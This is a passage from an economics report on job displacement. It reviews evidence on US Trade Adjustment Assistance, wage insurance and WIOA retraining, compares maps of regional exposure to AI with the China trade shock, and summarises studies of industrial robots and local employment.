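Communities received even less help than individual workers. In 1993 Congress set up loans and grants for counties that lost jobs to trade with Mexico and Canada. The programme took more than three years to start paying out and received less than $45 million in total. Congress created a broader programme for communities in 2009 and repealed it by 2012.

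### The lapse since 2022

The 2015 law that last renewed TAA included an end date. Since 1 July 2022 the U.S. Department of Labor has been unable to certify new groups of workers, although people who already qualified can finish their courses. TAA had 107,454 beneficiaries in fiscal 2021, three quarters of them from manufacturing, according to Gresser's *The Trade Adjustment Assistance program expired June 30* (2022). In fiscal 2023 it had 6,886 participants, of whom 3,110 were still receiving help at the end of that year, according to United Steelworkers' *TAA Termination Impacts* (2024).

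In March 2026 the programme was still serving only workers who had already been approved, and the Trump administration had proposed ending it altogether. A Senate bill pending since 2025 would revive it through the end of 2031. A House bill, the *TAA Modernization Act* (2026), would repeal the end date and use the June 2021 rules as a starting point.

### Participants and similar workers

The law entitled every eligible worker to help, so researchers could not withhold it from a random group. The research firm Mathematica, working with Social Policy Research Associates, therefore used matching in the study that D'Amico and Schochet summarise. The researchers compared TAA participants from 26 states, most of whom had lost their jobs in 2005 or 2006, with people who claimed unemployment insurance at about the same time but did not qualify for TAA. The two groups were similar in age, schooling,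 previous pay, years in the job and local area. The researchers followed both for up to four years.

About 66% of TAA participants received some training, compared with 27% of the comparison group. Participants earned much less for the first two years, as expected while they were training. By the fourth year they had nearly caught up, earning about $3,300 less than all the matched claimants and about the same as claimants who had used up their unemployment benefits. The first comparison probably understates TAA's effect, because it includes people who found a job within weeks and never needed a course. The second probably overstates it, because people who use up their benefits have had trouble finding work. D'Amico and Schochet treat the two figures as the ends of a range.

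Over the four years, participants had less total income than the comparison group, even counting the payments they received. To come out ahead, they would have needed to earn at least $2,124 a year more than the full group of matched claimants from the fifth year until retirement, or $757 a year more than those who had used up their benefits. The evaluators put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant. That figure excludes any gain from TAA making free trade policies easier to pass, which they thought could outweigh the cost even if it was modest.

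The averages combine groups with quite different results. About half of participants took income support without TAA-funded training, and they did worse than the comparison group throughout. Trainees had roughly caught up with the comparison group in employment by the fourth year. Younger participants caught up too, but older ones did not. Among people who took occupational training and had a job in the fourth year, only 37% worked in the occupation they had trained for.

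### Strict and lenient investigators

Matching can only account for differences that researchers can see. Hyman instead used chance differences in who reviewed each petition. The department assigned petitions mainly to whichever investigators had time, and some investigators approved far more petitions than others in the same industry. Two furniture workers laid off in similar circumstances could therefore have different chances of getting help, for reasons unrelated to their skills or their town.

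For each case, Hyman calculated the share of the investigator's other cases that ended in approval. Workers were about 6 percentage points more likely to be approved when that share was 10 points higher. As in the Westman Islands study, dividing the gap in later earnings between workers with lenient and strict investigators by the gap in their approval rates gives the effect of approval, provided that the investigator affected earnings only through the decision.

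Hyman applied this to Census earnings records for about 300,000 workers in 24 states and the District of Columbia between 1990 and 2011. Approved workers gave up about $10,000 of income while they trained. Ten years after the decision, they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers without approval. About two thirds of the gain came from working more and one third from higher pay. But the yearly gain shrank and had vanished after ten years.

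The gains faded only in states where courses were short. Most trainees took vocational courses, and Hyman suspects that the skills they learned went out of date.

In counties with above-median unemployment, the gains were almost double those elsewhere. Approved workers there were about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another commuting zone and 28 points more likely to change industry, when only about a quarter would otherwise have done either. The overall gain seems to come mainly from people who moved, although movers may differ from stayers in ways that Hyman could not measure. If so, training got people to leave hard-hit places even though hardly anyone used the programme's moving allowance.

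The estimated gain may be too large. Hyman estimates the effect of being approved, and at most about half of approved workers took part. If the others gained nothing, participants gained an average of at least $100,000 each over ten years. That is hard to believe, because these workers had earned about $27,000 a year before the layoff and most of the courses were short. Hyman instead regards the estimate as a lower bound on the gain to participants, because it averages in people who did not take part.

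The estimate also rests on workers whose link to trade was debatable, because any investigator would have approved a plant that had obviously lost its orders to imports. Hyman found no significant difference between industries more and less open to trade, which eases this concern slightly. The data exclude Michigan, Ohio and Wisconsin.

### Why the two studies disagree

| | Mathematica study | Hyman |
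|---|---|---|
| Layoffs | mostly 2005–2006 | 1990–2011 |
| Comparison | similar unemployed people not eligible for TAA | similar workers whose petitions went to stricter investigators |
| Follow-up | about four years | ten years |
| Whose gain it measures | people who took part | workers with approval, whether or not they took part |
| Effect on yearly earnings | between −$3,300 and 0 in the fourth year | about +$10,000 on average after training, falling to 0 by the tenth year |

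Much of the gap probably comes from who takes part. When Hyman compared approved workers with denied ones, approval seemed to lower earnings by about $960 a year. When Hyman instead used differences in investigators' leniency to estimate the effect, the same data showed a gain of over $10,000. Approved workers came disproportionately from industries in trouble, so they would have earned less anyway. The Mathematica study matched people carefully, but its data did not show whether a worker had, for example, a cousin who was hiring. A worker who expects a long search is more likely to sign up for two years of classes than a similar worker with that kind of job lead.

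The recession also matters because about half of the trainees in the Mathematica study finished their courses after it had begun, when many people in the comparison group had already found jobs. Hyman's data cover two decades, so they include trainees who finished in better years.

The gains Hyman found appear soon after training ends, so a four-year study should have picked up at least part of them. The longer follow-up therefore explains less of the difference in results than it might seem to.

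Hyman's method better accounts for who takes part, and the results are fairly good evidence that TAA helped some workers for several years. The value to society is less clear. Hyman estimates a yearly return of between 0% and 9.1% on the public and private cost, depending on how much harm the necessary taxes do, and the extra tax revenue did not cover the cost of the programme.

### Wage insurance

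Some workers who took lower-paid jobs could receive wage insurance instead of retraining. Congress introduced it as a pilot in 2002 and expanded it in 2009. It paid workers aged 50 or older up to half the gap between their old and new wages, for up to two years and $10,000 in total. Someone whose annual wage fell from $48,000 to $36,000 would get $6,000 in the first year and $4,000 in the second.

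In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) compared workers who were just over 50 when they lost their jobs with workers who were just under. They explain on Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, that people who claim wage insurance may differ from those who don't. People aged 49 and 51, however, should be much alike apart from their eligibility.

According to Leibenluft's summary, eligibility raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17% in the first two years, but the effect then faded to zero. Eligibility also raised total earnings by $18,000 over four years, mostly because people went back to work sooner. The programme brought the government more revenue than it cost. The higher total earnings suggest that the payments did not usually push people into poor jobs that they were stuck in once the money ran out, which had been a worry beforehand.

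Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021), in *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories*, found, using Virginia records, that wage insurance and TAA training may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings. If so, wage insurance looks like the better choice for an older worker because, unlike training, it doesn't require two years out of work. However, the study covers only one state, and few people claimed wage insurance when it was new.

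Among workers who lose their jobs to AI, the terms would make a real difference to a call-centre worker who takes a shop job, but a programmer whose pay fell from $150,000 to $80,000 would get nothing. Only people who earned $50,000 or less in the new job qualified ($55,000 under the 2009 rules).

### Retraining workers exposed to AI

Most federal retraining now runs through the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), which funds courses for unemployed and low-income people regardless of why they lost their jobs. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) uses WIOA records to study how well training works for people who leave jobs that AI could partly do. The most common of these jobs were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk.

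The researchers matched each of about 108,000 trainees with someone who had received only help with finding a job. Both people in each pair came from the same broad occupation, had similar exposure to AI and left the programme in the same year. The researchers then compared their earnings in the three quarters after the programme. They argue that the comparison is fair partly because caseworkers decide who gets a course, but caseworkers may pick the people they expect to do well.

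Trainees from jobs highly exposed to AI earned about $1,470 (roughly 14%) more per quarter than matched comparison workers. This gain was about 25% smaller than the gain for trainees from less exposed jobs. Trainees who aimed for a highly exposed job gained only about $1,040, which is 29% less than the average for trainees from exposed jobs, so training raised earnings more for those who aimed for less exposed work.

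The researchers have since revised the paper and added data for 2024. In the new version, the gain for workers from exposed jobs rises from about $1,000 per quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. The researchers attribute the rise mainly to moves into less exposed occupations, and to a lesser extent to courses that teach skills useful alongside AI.

They also estimated that 25 to 40% of occupations are "AI retrainable", meaning that people who left them tended to move into better-paid jobs that were more exposed to AI. Legal occupations, mostly paralegals, ranked highest. The estimate uses wages paid within three quarters of the course, during years when AI had displaced few people. A paralegal who moves into a better-paid job that AI then takes over would still count as a success.

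Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, use over 23 million WIOA records for 2017–2023 to show that the programme rarely moved people into work less exposed to automation, and that many participants went back to their old field. Participants who did well mostly did so because their pay rose. This might have happened anyway, since people tend to seek help when their pay is unusually low.

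The two papers' findings may differ less than they appear to. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues counted about 1.7 million occupational courses over 2012–2023, so most of the 23 million records must belong to people who received a lighter service, such as job search advice. Jacobs and Canedy also measure exposure by how routine a job's tasks are, which was a good guide to what older software could do. Language models can also do much non-routine office work, so the same job change may look safe by one paper's measure and risky by the other's.

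### Vacancies, age and the choice of course

An evaluation compares people who got help with people who didn't. In a depressed town, those who got help can take jobs that would otherwise have gone to the others. Suppose 200 laid-off workers compete for 100 vacancies, and half of them take a course. If 70 of the trained workers and 30 of the others get jobs, an evaluator would find that training raised employment by 40 percentage points, but 100 people would be out of work with or without the course. The 40 points are a relative effect between workers rather than between regions. The wage insurance study has the same weakness, because a 51-year-old may get a job that would otherwise have gone to a 49-year-old from the same plant.

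Hyman's evidence on TAA is somewhat reassuring, since trained workers in hard-hit counties often moved or changed industry instead of competing with their old colleagues. But that requires vacancies elsewhere. The recent gains in the WIOA data came when employers were unusually short of workers, and the first version of the paper suggests that the shortage partly explains them. An earlier review of more than 200 evaluations instead found that training worked better when jobs were scarce, so it is uncertain how the job market affects the results of training. If AI displaced office workers in many cities at once, the estimate of $3,000 per quarter would probably be too optimistic.

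Older workers also have less time to earn back the cost of retraining, as they do with moving. The median TAA participant was 51, according to the Progressive Policy Institute, and half had no schooling beyond high school. Someone who finishes a two-year course at 53 has about 12 years to do so, which may be one reason older participants had not caught up in the Mathematica study. The WIOA results might not carry over to displaced professionals, because the trainees had earned only about $40,000 a year.

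Finally, AI may change the job that a course leads to. Between 2001 and 2007, TAA trainees most often aimed to become computer operators, office clerks, transcribing-machine operators, medical assistants and nursing aides. The last two still look like reasonable choices, but software has since taken over much of the work in the other three, and office clerks are now among the most exposed workers in the WIOA data. Those choices were reasonable at the time because employers were hiring for these jobs. Longer courses seemed to protect TAA trainees against their skills going out of date, but they also leave more time for AI to change the job before the trainee starts it.

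### Deciding whether AI caused a layoff

TAA also shows how hard it is to base eligibility for help on the cause of a layoff. Investigators had subpoena power and import data, yet they disagreed often enough for Hyman to base a study on their differences, and workers assigned to stricter investigators were more likely to be denied help. Layoffs caused by AI would be harder to identify, because an employer may buy new software, lose customers and reorganise in the same year, and there is no equivalent of import data for the work a language model does.

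Leibenluft therefore argues for better help for everyone who loses a job, with anything specific to AI as a supplement. Otherwise a well-paid analyst displaced by AI could get far more than a low-paid worker laid off for another reason. The case for targeting is that some shocks do more damage than ordinary layoffs because they hit the same places at once, as Chinese imports did. Leibenluft accepts this, but thinks a main reason TAA reached so few of the workers it was meant for was the fear of helping anyone else. General help also costs more, and it failed politically when President Nixon proposed replacing TAA with better unemployment benefits for all in 1973 and Congress expanded TAA instead.

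Under the rules in effect in June 2021, a claims clerk in Ohio whose employer moved the job to Manila could have qualified for TAA. If the employer had given the same work to software, the clerk would have received only the help available to any unemployed person.

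## Which American regions are most exposed to AI

It is hard to tell which layoffs AI has caused, so researchers estimate where it could displace workers by looking at the work people do. A claims clerk in Ohio does much the same work as one in Connecticut, so they assume AI could do the same share of it in both places. A region's exposure then depends on its mix of jobs. By most measures, exposure is highest in cities such as San Jose, Seattle, Washington, D.C. and Boston, where many people write code and reports for a living, and lowest in places that depend on factories, farms or hotels.

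### Building a regional score

Many of the maps use occupational scores from a 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning and two colleagues. Human reviewers and GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, judged whether a language model could cut the time needed for each of a job's tasks by at least half. In the most common version, an occupation's score is the share of its tasks that meet this test, with a task counted as half if the model would also need extra software.

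To score a region, researchers multiply each occupation's score by its share of local jobs and add up the results:

exposure_i = Σ_o (s_io × e_o)

Here s_io is the share of region i's jobs that are in occupation o, and e_o is the occupation's score. This is a shift-share measure like the one for Millford and Weston, except that e_o is a judgement about what AI could do, while the earlier measure used growth in Chinese imports that had already happened.

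Digital Planet, a research centre at Tufts University, combines the Eloundou scores with two older sets of scores. Its *AI and the Emerging Geography of American Job Risk Methodology* uses Abilene, Texas, as an example. Abilene's 50 chief executives have a score of 0.63 each, for a total of 31.5. Adding the totals for every other occupation gives 31,890.5, and dividing by Abilene's 63,940 workers gives a score of 0.50.

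That 0.50 is an average over very different jobs and does not mean that half of them will disappear. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), which ranks occupations using five sets of scores, lists the main pitfalls in interpreting them. The scores do not separate AI that replaces workers from AI that makes them faster. They treat the tasks in a job as independent, although a lawyer who drafts contracts in half the time may still have to wait for the client. The theoretical scores also describe AI as it was in mid-2023 or earlier, and language models can now do far more.

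### What the main maps measure

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, applied the Eloundou scores to every county. Its report *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts will likely differ* estimates that 43% of workers in San Jose could see AI change at least half of their tasks, compared with 31% in Las Vegas, where many people work in hotels. The average is 35% in metropolitan areas and 30% elsewhere. The gap can be larger within a state. In California, the share is 42.8% in Santa Clara County, which includes San Jose, and 26.7% in rural Mono County. Earlier Brookings research on older kinds of automation found the most disruption in small towns in the South and the industrial Midwest.

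Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, measured AI exposure using job advertisements instead of existing jobs. It rated almost 2,900 workplace skills by how much generative AI could change the way people perform them, then estimated the share of exposed skills in a typical local advertisement over the year to May 2026. Scores across 386 metropolitan areas range from about 40 to 60 and average 44. The top five are San Jose (59), Seattle (57), Washington (54), San Francisco (53) and Austin (52). Lexington Park in Maryland and Huntsville in Alabama are also in the top ten because many of their advertisements are for defence and engineering jobs. Homosassa Springs in Florida and Gettysburg in Pennsylvania score lowest, at about 40.

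Exposure scores based on job advertisements can be misleading because they reflect only who is hiring. If software firms in San Jose stopped hiring programmers, the city's score would fall just as its programmers' job prospects worsened. Indeed Hiring Lab notes that the number of postings is already somewhat lower in highly exposed metros.

Two newer maps are based on what people use AI for. Anthropic publishes data on the tasks that users bring to its language model, Claude. *The political geography of AI exposure* (Muro, Jones and Methkupally, 2026) uses these data for another Brookings map, and gives double weight to uses in which Claude completes a task with little input from the user. In the 100 most exposed counties, which include Manhattan, San Francisco and Boulder, between 14% and 19% of workers are in occupations where people already use AI more to automate tasks than to assist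 with them. State exposure ranges from about 10% in Nevada, Mississippi, Wyoming and North Dakota to a high of 17%.

Berry (2026), in *MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics Launches AI Labor Exposure Map*, describes a map by Pierre Bouquet and Luca Mouchel. They assume that every employer adopts AI and uses it to replace as much labour as the Claude data suggest is possible. AI would then do the work of about 18 million full-time workers. That is 13% of the workforce, but 16% of all wages, because the exposed jobs pay better than average. The share is 20% in Washington, D.C., and 10% in Wyoming. Using the Eloundou scores instead of the Claude data doubles the total to 36 million. Berry stresses that neither figure is a prediction of layoffs.

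Only one of the well-known maps looks very different. *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) catalogues more than 13,000 AI tools and estimates the share of all American wages that pays for skills these tools can perform. The share is 2.2% when only technology jobs are counted, and it is highest in Washington State (4.2%), Virginia (3.6%) and California (3.0%). Including administrative, financial and professional work raises the national share to 11.7%, and Delaware, South Dakota and Utah overtake California. Tennessee rises from 1.3% to 11.6%, largely because factories and warehouses also employ people to schedule, invoice and keep records.

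Chopra and his co-authors checked their results against the Claude data by sorting states into three groups on each measure. They found that 69% of states fell in the same group on both, compared with about a third expected by chance. However, they tested only the technology part of the index, so the check does not validate the ranking that puts South Dakota above California.

Digital Planet's index is the only one that projects job losses. The table compares the most exposed place on each map with the average.

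| Map | What it counts | Most exposed place | Average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings | Workers for whom AI could change half their tasks | San Jose, 43% | 35% (metros) | 1.2 |
| Indeed Hiring Lab | Exposed skills in a typical job advertisement | San Jose, 59 | 44 | 1.3 |
| Berry | Work that Claude could do if every employer adopted it | Washington, D.C., 20% | 13% | 1.5 |
| Digital Planet | Jobs that AI would eliminate | Washington, D.C., 11.3% | 6% | 1.8 |
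| Chopra and colleagues | Wages for skills that AI tools can perform, technology jobs only | Washington State, 4.2% | 2.2% | 1.9 |

The ratios are only roughly comparable because some maps rank metropolitan areas and others rank states. The ratios are higher for maps that count a narrower kind of work.

### How exposure becomes a projected loss

Digital Planet's *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* projects that AI will eliminate 9.3 million of 151 million American jobs, with a range of 2.7 million to 19.5 million depending on how fast employers adopt it. *Fletcher's Digital Planet launches American AI Jobs Risk Index*, a press release from the Tufts school that houses the centre, gives a horizon of two to five years. The projection excludes any new jobs that AI might create, because the evidence for them comes mostly from employer surveys. It therefore estimates gross losses, and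 total employment could fall by much less.

Digital Planet gets from exposure to job loss in four steps, and each one needs an assumption.

1. Records of what people do with Claude and with Microsoft's Copilot show which kinds of work they automate most. The records give only relative amounts, so Digital Planet assumes that the most automated tasks are already 25% automated and scales the others to match.
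2. Every task then moves the same distance along the same S-shaped curve, on which automation starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. A task that is 25% automated today ends at 98%, one at 10% ends at 94%, and one at 1% ends at 60%.
3. To turn lost tasks into lost jobs, Digital Planet uses a relationship that the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson estimated from recent decades. Employment in an occupation tends to fall when it loses tasks, and also when the remaining tasks demand more expertise, since fewer people then qualify.
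4. Jobs that involve physical work get a discount. Depending on how physical the job is, Digital Planet cuts the projected loss by a third, by two thirds or to nothing. It also sets the loss for legislators to zero, because market forces do not determine how many there are.

The first two assumptions have a large effect on the results. If the most automated tasks were 10% automated today instead of 25%, a task now rated at 1% would start at 0.4% and end at 37% instead of 60%. The curve is not tied to calendar dates, so the horizon of two to five years is a separate judgement about the pace of automation. The third step assumes that employers will respond to AI as they did to earlier, mostly slower changes in what their workers did.

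Digital Planet then applies the same loss rate to an occupation everywhere, so computer programmers lose 55% of their jobs in both San Jose and Enid, Oklahoma. Projected losses are largest as a share of local jobs in San Jose, Washington, Durham, San Francisco, Seattle, Austin, Boston and Raleigh, and smallest in places such as Enid and Kokomo, Indiana. The New York metropolitan area would lose the most jobs in total, more than 600,000 of about 9 million. The method counts only jobs that AI replaces directly, not those lost through the local multiplier.

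### Who could cope with losing a job

A programmer in San Jose and a secretary in Laramie, Wyoming, may have equally exposed jobs and very different prospects after a layoff. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, measure that difference with an index of adaptive capacity. Manning is the same economist who worked on the Eloundou scores. The index covers 356 occupations with 96% of American workers and has four parts:

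- savings, meaning the median wealth that workers in the occupation could draw on quickly, not counting homes, cars or businesses
- transferable skills
- the density of jobs in the places where the occupation's workers live
- age, measured by the share of workers who are 55 or older, which lowers the score

For transferable skills, they compare each occupation's profile in the O*NET database with those of all the others:

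T_i = Σ_j [ jobs_j × similarity_ij × (1 + growth_j) ] / Σ_j [ jobs_j × (1 + growth_j) ]

An occupation scores well if its skills resemble those of occupations that employ many people and that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects to grow. Macaluso's measure of skill remoteness is similar, but it uses the jobs in one city rather than in the whole country.

Manning and Aguirre put the four parts on a common scale, average them with equal weights, and rank occupations from 0 to 100%. A score of 14% means the average worker in the occupation is better placed than only 14% of American workers. They chose equal weights for simplicity, but the general pattern holds under most of the alternatives they tried.

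Exposure to AI and adaptive capacity tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.5. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of jobs, 26.5 million have above-average adaptive capacity. But 6.1 million are in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity, and most of them do clerical work.

| Occupation | Exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 59% | 14% | 1.7 million |
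| Office clerks (general) | 50% | 22% | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23% | 831,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30% | 965,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99% | 341,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100% | 385,000 |

The first two occupations account for about two thirds of the 6.1 million. Raising the cutoff from 25% to just above 30% would add receptionists, who narrowly miss it now, as well as claims clerks, translators and tax preparers, and would increase the total to about 7.4 million. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a shorter Brookings version of the work, that 86% of the 6.1 million are women.

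### Technology hubs, state capitals and college towns

These 6.1 million workers generally make up a smaller share of jobs where AI exposure is higher. They hold 2.9% of jobs in San Jose, 3.1% in Seattle and 3.4% in San Francisco, compared with a metropolitan average of 3.9%. Most of the exposed workers in those cities have savings and skills that other employers want. The same is probably true of Boston, where the exposed jobs are similar.

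The highest shares are in college towns such as Laramie, Stillwater in Oklahoma and Huntsville in Texas, in state capitals such as Springfield in Illinois, Carson City in Nevada and Frankfort in Kentucky, and in small towns in New Mexico and Oklahoma. Universities and state governments employ many people to process forms, keep records and answer enquiries, and in a small town those jobs make up a larger share of all jobs.

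The share of workers who are vulnerable varies fairly little across 927 metropolitan and smaller urban areas. It ranges from 2.4% to 6.9%, and 90% of areas fall between 3.1% and 5.2%. In a town with 20,000 jobs, 1,380 workers would be vulnerable at the highest share and 780 at the average. If AI displaced half of them in each case, the more exposed town would lose 300 more jobs, or 1.5% of its total. Millford, by comparison, lost 6% of its jobs before any knock-on effects. Large cities have far more vulnerable workers than small towns, even where their share is low.

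The map probably understates how much worse off a clerk in Laramie is. The index gives each occupation one score for the whole country, so it uses the same national average job density for a secretary in San Jose and one in Laramie, though the actual densities could differ greatly. If a state government cut hundreds of clerical jobs in Springfield, few other local employers would need that many clerks. Some of the laid-off clerks would also have partners with steady work in town, and having such a partner kept many of Newfoundland's laid-off plant workers from leaving.

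Some towns are vulnerable in both ways. Digital Planet's 25 cities at highest risk of job loss include the university towns of Ann Arbor, Ithaca and Madison, and it also projects high losses for the state capitals Tallahassee and Olympia. Exposed workers in these places include well-paid researchers and analysts as well as clerks. Public employers may be slower than private firms to cut staff, and none of the maps accounts for that.

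### The case against the China shock comparison

The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington think tank, has made the fullest case that AI will not do to office workers what Chinese imports did to factory workers. EIG's *AI versus the China Shock* first identifies the workers exposed to each shock. For China, these are workers in industries where Chinese imports grew by at least 15% of the industry's output between 1991 and 2007. The figure was 77% in footwear and 70% in toys and sporting goods. Industries that met the 15% threshold employed about 6 million people, or 5% of American workers. Another 14% had some exposure, and 82% had none.

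Nobody knows what share of a job's tasks AI must take over before the job is at risk, so EIG tries several cutoffs, using the Eloundou scores. If workers count as exposed when AI could do at least 90% of their tasks, less than 1% of the workforce is exposed. With a cutoff of 50%, the share is 27%.

Workers exposed to AI are better educated than those who were exposed to Chinese imports, whichever cutoff EIG uses. Most of the workers exposed to Chinese imports had no more than a high school education, and 6% had an advanced degree. Most of the 27% exposed to AI have at least a bachelor's degree, 18% have an advanced degree, and 17% have no more than a high school education. Because Americans have more schooling now than in the early 1990s, EIG also compared each group with other workers of its own time. Workers exposed to Chinese imports were 10 percentage points more likely than average to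 have stopped at high school, while those exposed to AI are 14 to 24 points less likely.

Workers exposed to AI are also better paid than those exposed to the China shock. A third of the workers exposed to China were among the top third of earners, compared with 43% of the broadest AI group and nearly two thirds of the narrowest. This matters because well-paid workers coped with the China shock much better. Low-wage workers in the most exposed industries lost the equivalent of 1.2 years' pay over 16 years, while the highest-paid third lost almost nothing, mostly because they moved to other firms and industries before the mass layoffs. Later results from Autor and colleagues, and Yagan's on the Great Recession, are consistent with this.

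Exposure to AI is spread more evenly across American regions than exposure to Chinese imports was. The ten commuting zones most exposed to AI have only 1.2 times the average exposure. The ten most exposed to Chinese imports had on average 5.8 times the exposure of a typical zone, the next 40 had 3.2 times, and the next 50 had 2.1 times. Americans lose about 30 million jobs a year to layoffs and closures even outside recessions, and most of those workers find new ones. EIG argues that the few million jobs lost to China would have been absorbed by this ordinary turnover if they had been spread evenly, but they were concentrated in a small number of factory towns.

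Places exposed to AI have many more graduates than average, whereas places exposed to the China shock had slightly fewer. Places with more graduates recovered better from that shock, so EIG concludes that AI threatens the kinds of people and places that came through it well.

EIG says it could be wrong if AI agents replace people who work on laptops very quickly, or displace most of the 27%. It thinks both are unlikely because replacing millions of workers would require data centres and chips that take time to build. If either happened, the Federal Reserve could do more about it than it could about the China shock, because lower interest rates raise spending everywhere, which helps a country in a general slump much more than it helps one depressed town. Losses on that scale would also come with fast economic growth, which would raise demand for other kinds of work.

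### Flat exposure and uneven losses

EIG's China figures measure imports that had arrived by 2007, while its AI figures measure work that AI might do one day. The closest equivalent for 1990 would be a map of all the factory work that China might one day do. Exposure on that map would have been spread much more evenly than on the one economists drew afterwards, because only about a third of manufacturing workers ended up in the heavily exposed group. It would still have been less even than on the AI maps. In 2000, the share of adults working in manufacturing was about four times as high in North Hickory as in the country as a whole.

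AI could produce uneven losses from even exposure in the same way, if employers replace some kinds of exposed work and leave the rest alone. Suppose two cities have these jobs:

| Occupational exposure score | City A, share of jobs | City B, share of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 65% |
| Average exposure | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Two cities with the same overall exposure to AI can lose very different shares of their jobs. Suppose 20% of jobs in City A score 0.8 for exposure, compared with 5% in City B. If employers cut a quarter of those jobs and keep all the others, City A loses 5% of its jobs and City B loses 1.25%. Chopra and colleagues find that Virginia and Iowa both score a little over 12% on their index, but Virginia's exposure is mostly in finance and technology, while Iowa's is spread across many industries. A breakthrough in automating financial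 work would hit Virginia much harder.

Still, EIG's case is strong on concentration, because no American map shows anything close to that of the China shock. The most exposed place on any of them has less than twice the average, even on Digital Planet's map, which tries to measure losses directly. Manning and Aguirre's most vulnerable town has about 1.8 times the average share of vulnerable workers. To match the China shock's ratio of 5.8, AI would have to eliminate a few specialised occupations and spare almost everything else.

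### A bigger or faster shock

A town's job losses depend on both the size of the national shock and how unevenly it falls. EIG's 6 million workers were 5% of the workforce, which implies a total of about 120 million. If Chinese imports eliminated 2 million jobs, the top of the usual range, the country lost 1.7% of its jobs. If losses were proportional to exposure, the ten most exposed zones lost nearly 10%. If AI eliminated 9.3 million of 151 million jobs, the average zone would lose 6% and the ten zones most exposed to AI would lose 7%. At Digital Planet's upper figure of 19.5 million, the average zone would lose 13%, more than the estimated loss in the zones most exposed to Chinese imports.

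These figures exclude new jobs, which could change the results completely. But they show that a large enough shock, spread evenly across the country, can be as severe in an ordinary town as the China shock was in the worst-hit places. Moving would help little, because most other places would be hit about as hard.

EIG's point about interest rates is a good reply on total spending, but it is less convincing if employers use more software to meet the extra demand. Lower interest rates would create jobs for builders and nurses sooner than for paralegals.

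The shortage of computing power would slow the shock but might also make it less even. If employers can't get enough computing power to automate everything, they will probably start with the work of highly paid people, where automation saves the most money. These workers live disproportionately in San Jose, Seattle and Boston.

EIG's averages also leave out a large group of less educated workers. If 27% of workers are exposed to AI and 17% of those have a high school education or less, they make up about 4.6% of the workforce. That is nearly as large as the entire group most exposed to China, including graduates. Less educated workers are a minority of those exposed to AI only because so many graduates are exposed too.

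### Evidence from isolated layoffs

Most of what economists know about coping with job loss comes from studies of workers who lost their jobs while other employers were still hiring for similar work. Manning and colleagues warn that their index may be most useful in that situation. If AI hits many related occupations at once, the number of jobs available may matter more than a worker's savings or age. EIG's evidence has the same limitation. Well-paid factory workers did fine after 2000 because they could move to firms and industries that Chinese imports had not affected.

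The evidence that education protects people is also more mixed than EIG suggests. Manning and Aguirre cite an American study in which displaced workers with a bachelor's degree lost 20% of their wages while high school dropouts lost 3%, presumably because graduates had more skills tied to one employer. Swedish research found that workers with more education had smaller losses. Manning and Aguirre left education out of the index and measured skills directly.

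The score for transferable skills could be fragile. Suppose half of all jobs are in offices and half involve manual work. An analyst's skills have a similarity of 0.9 to those used in office jobs and 0.3 to those used in manual jobs, while a carpenter's have similarities of 0.3 and 0.7. With no growth in either kind of job, the formula gives the analyst 0.60 and the carpenter 0.50. If AI then eliminates half of the office jobs, the analyst's score falls to 0.50 and the carpenter's rises to 0.57.

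Manning and Aguirre's formula allows for growth and decline, but its growth rates come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections for 2024 to 2034. According to the bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, the projections assume that technology will advance about as fast as it has in the past, with cautious adjustments for particular occupations. The bureau acknowledges that AI could make technology advance faster than that. If it does, the analysts and managers at the top of the index would lose the most, because many of the jobs they could move into are also exposed to AI.

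## Measured effects of robots and AI on local employment

Exposure maps show where AI could change jobs, but not whether employers in San Jose or Seattle have cut any. Economists look for job losses by comparing regions, as they did to study Chinese imports. They first used this method on automation to study industrial robots, which spread through a few factory industries after 1990 and affected some regions far more than others.

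### Robots in American commuting zones

An industrial robot works without an operator, and engineers can reprogram it for several manual jobs, such as welding, painting and packing. The number of industrial robots in the United States rose fourfold between 1993 and 2007, adding about one robot per thousand workers. The car industry had 38% of the robots.

*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) estimated how robots affected local employment. Its shift-share measure of exposure, slightly simplified, multiplies the number of robots each industry added per thousand workers by that industry's share of a commuting zone's jobs before robots spread, then sums the results across industries. If car makers added 25 robots per thousand workers and no other industry added any, a zone with 20% of its jobs in car plants would have an exposure of 5, and a zone with 2% would have an exposure of 0.5.

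Acemoglu and Restrepo's instrument was the growth of robots in the same industries in European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting them, much as the China shock studies used other rich countries' imports from China. They found no strong link between an industry's use of robots and its competition from Chinese or Mexican imports. The zones most exposed to robots had also followed the same job trends as other zones between 1970 and 1990.

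One more robot per thousand workers lowered a zone's employment-to-population ratio by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77%, relative to a zone with no exposure. A zone with a thousand workers has roughly 1,600 working-age adults, so this comes to about six lost jobs per robot. Some of the losses were in construction, shops and personal services, because factory workers had less to spend. In the example, the employment-to-population ratio would fall by about 2 percentage points in the town with many car plants and by 0.2 in the other town.

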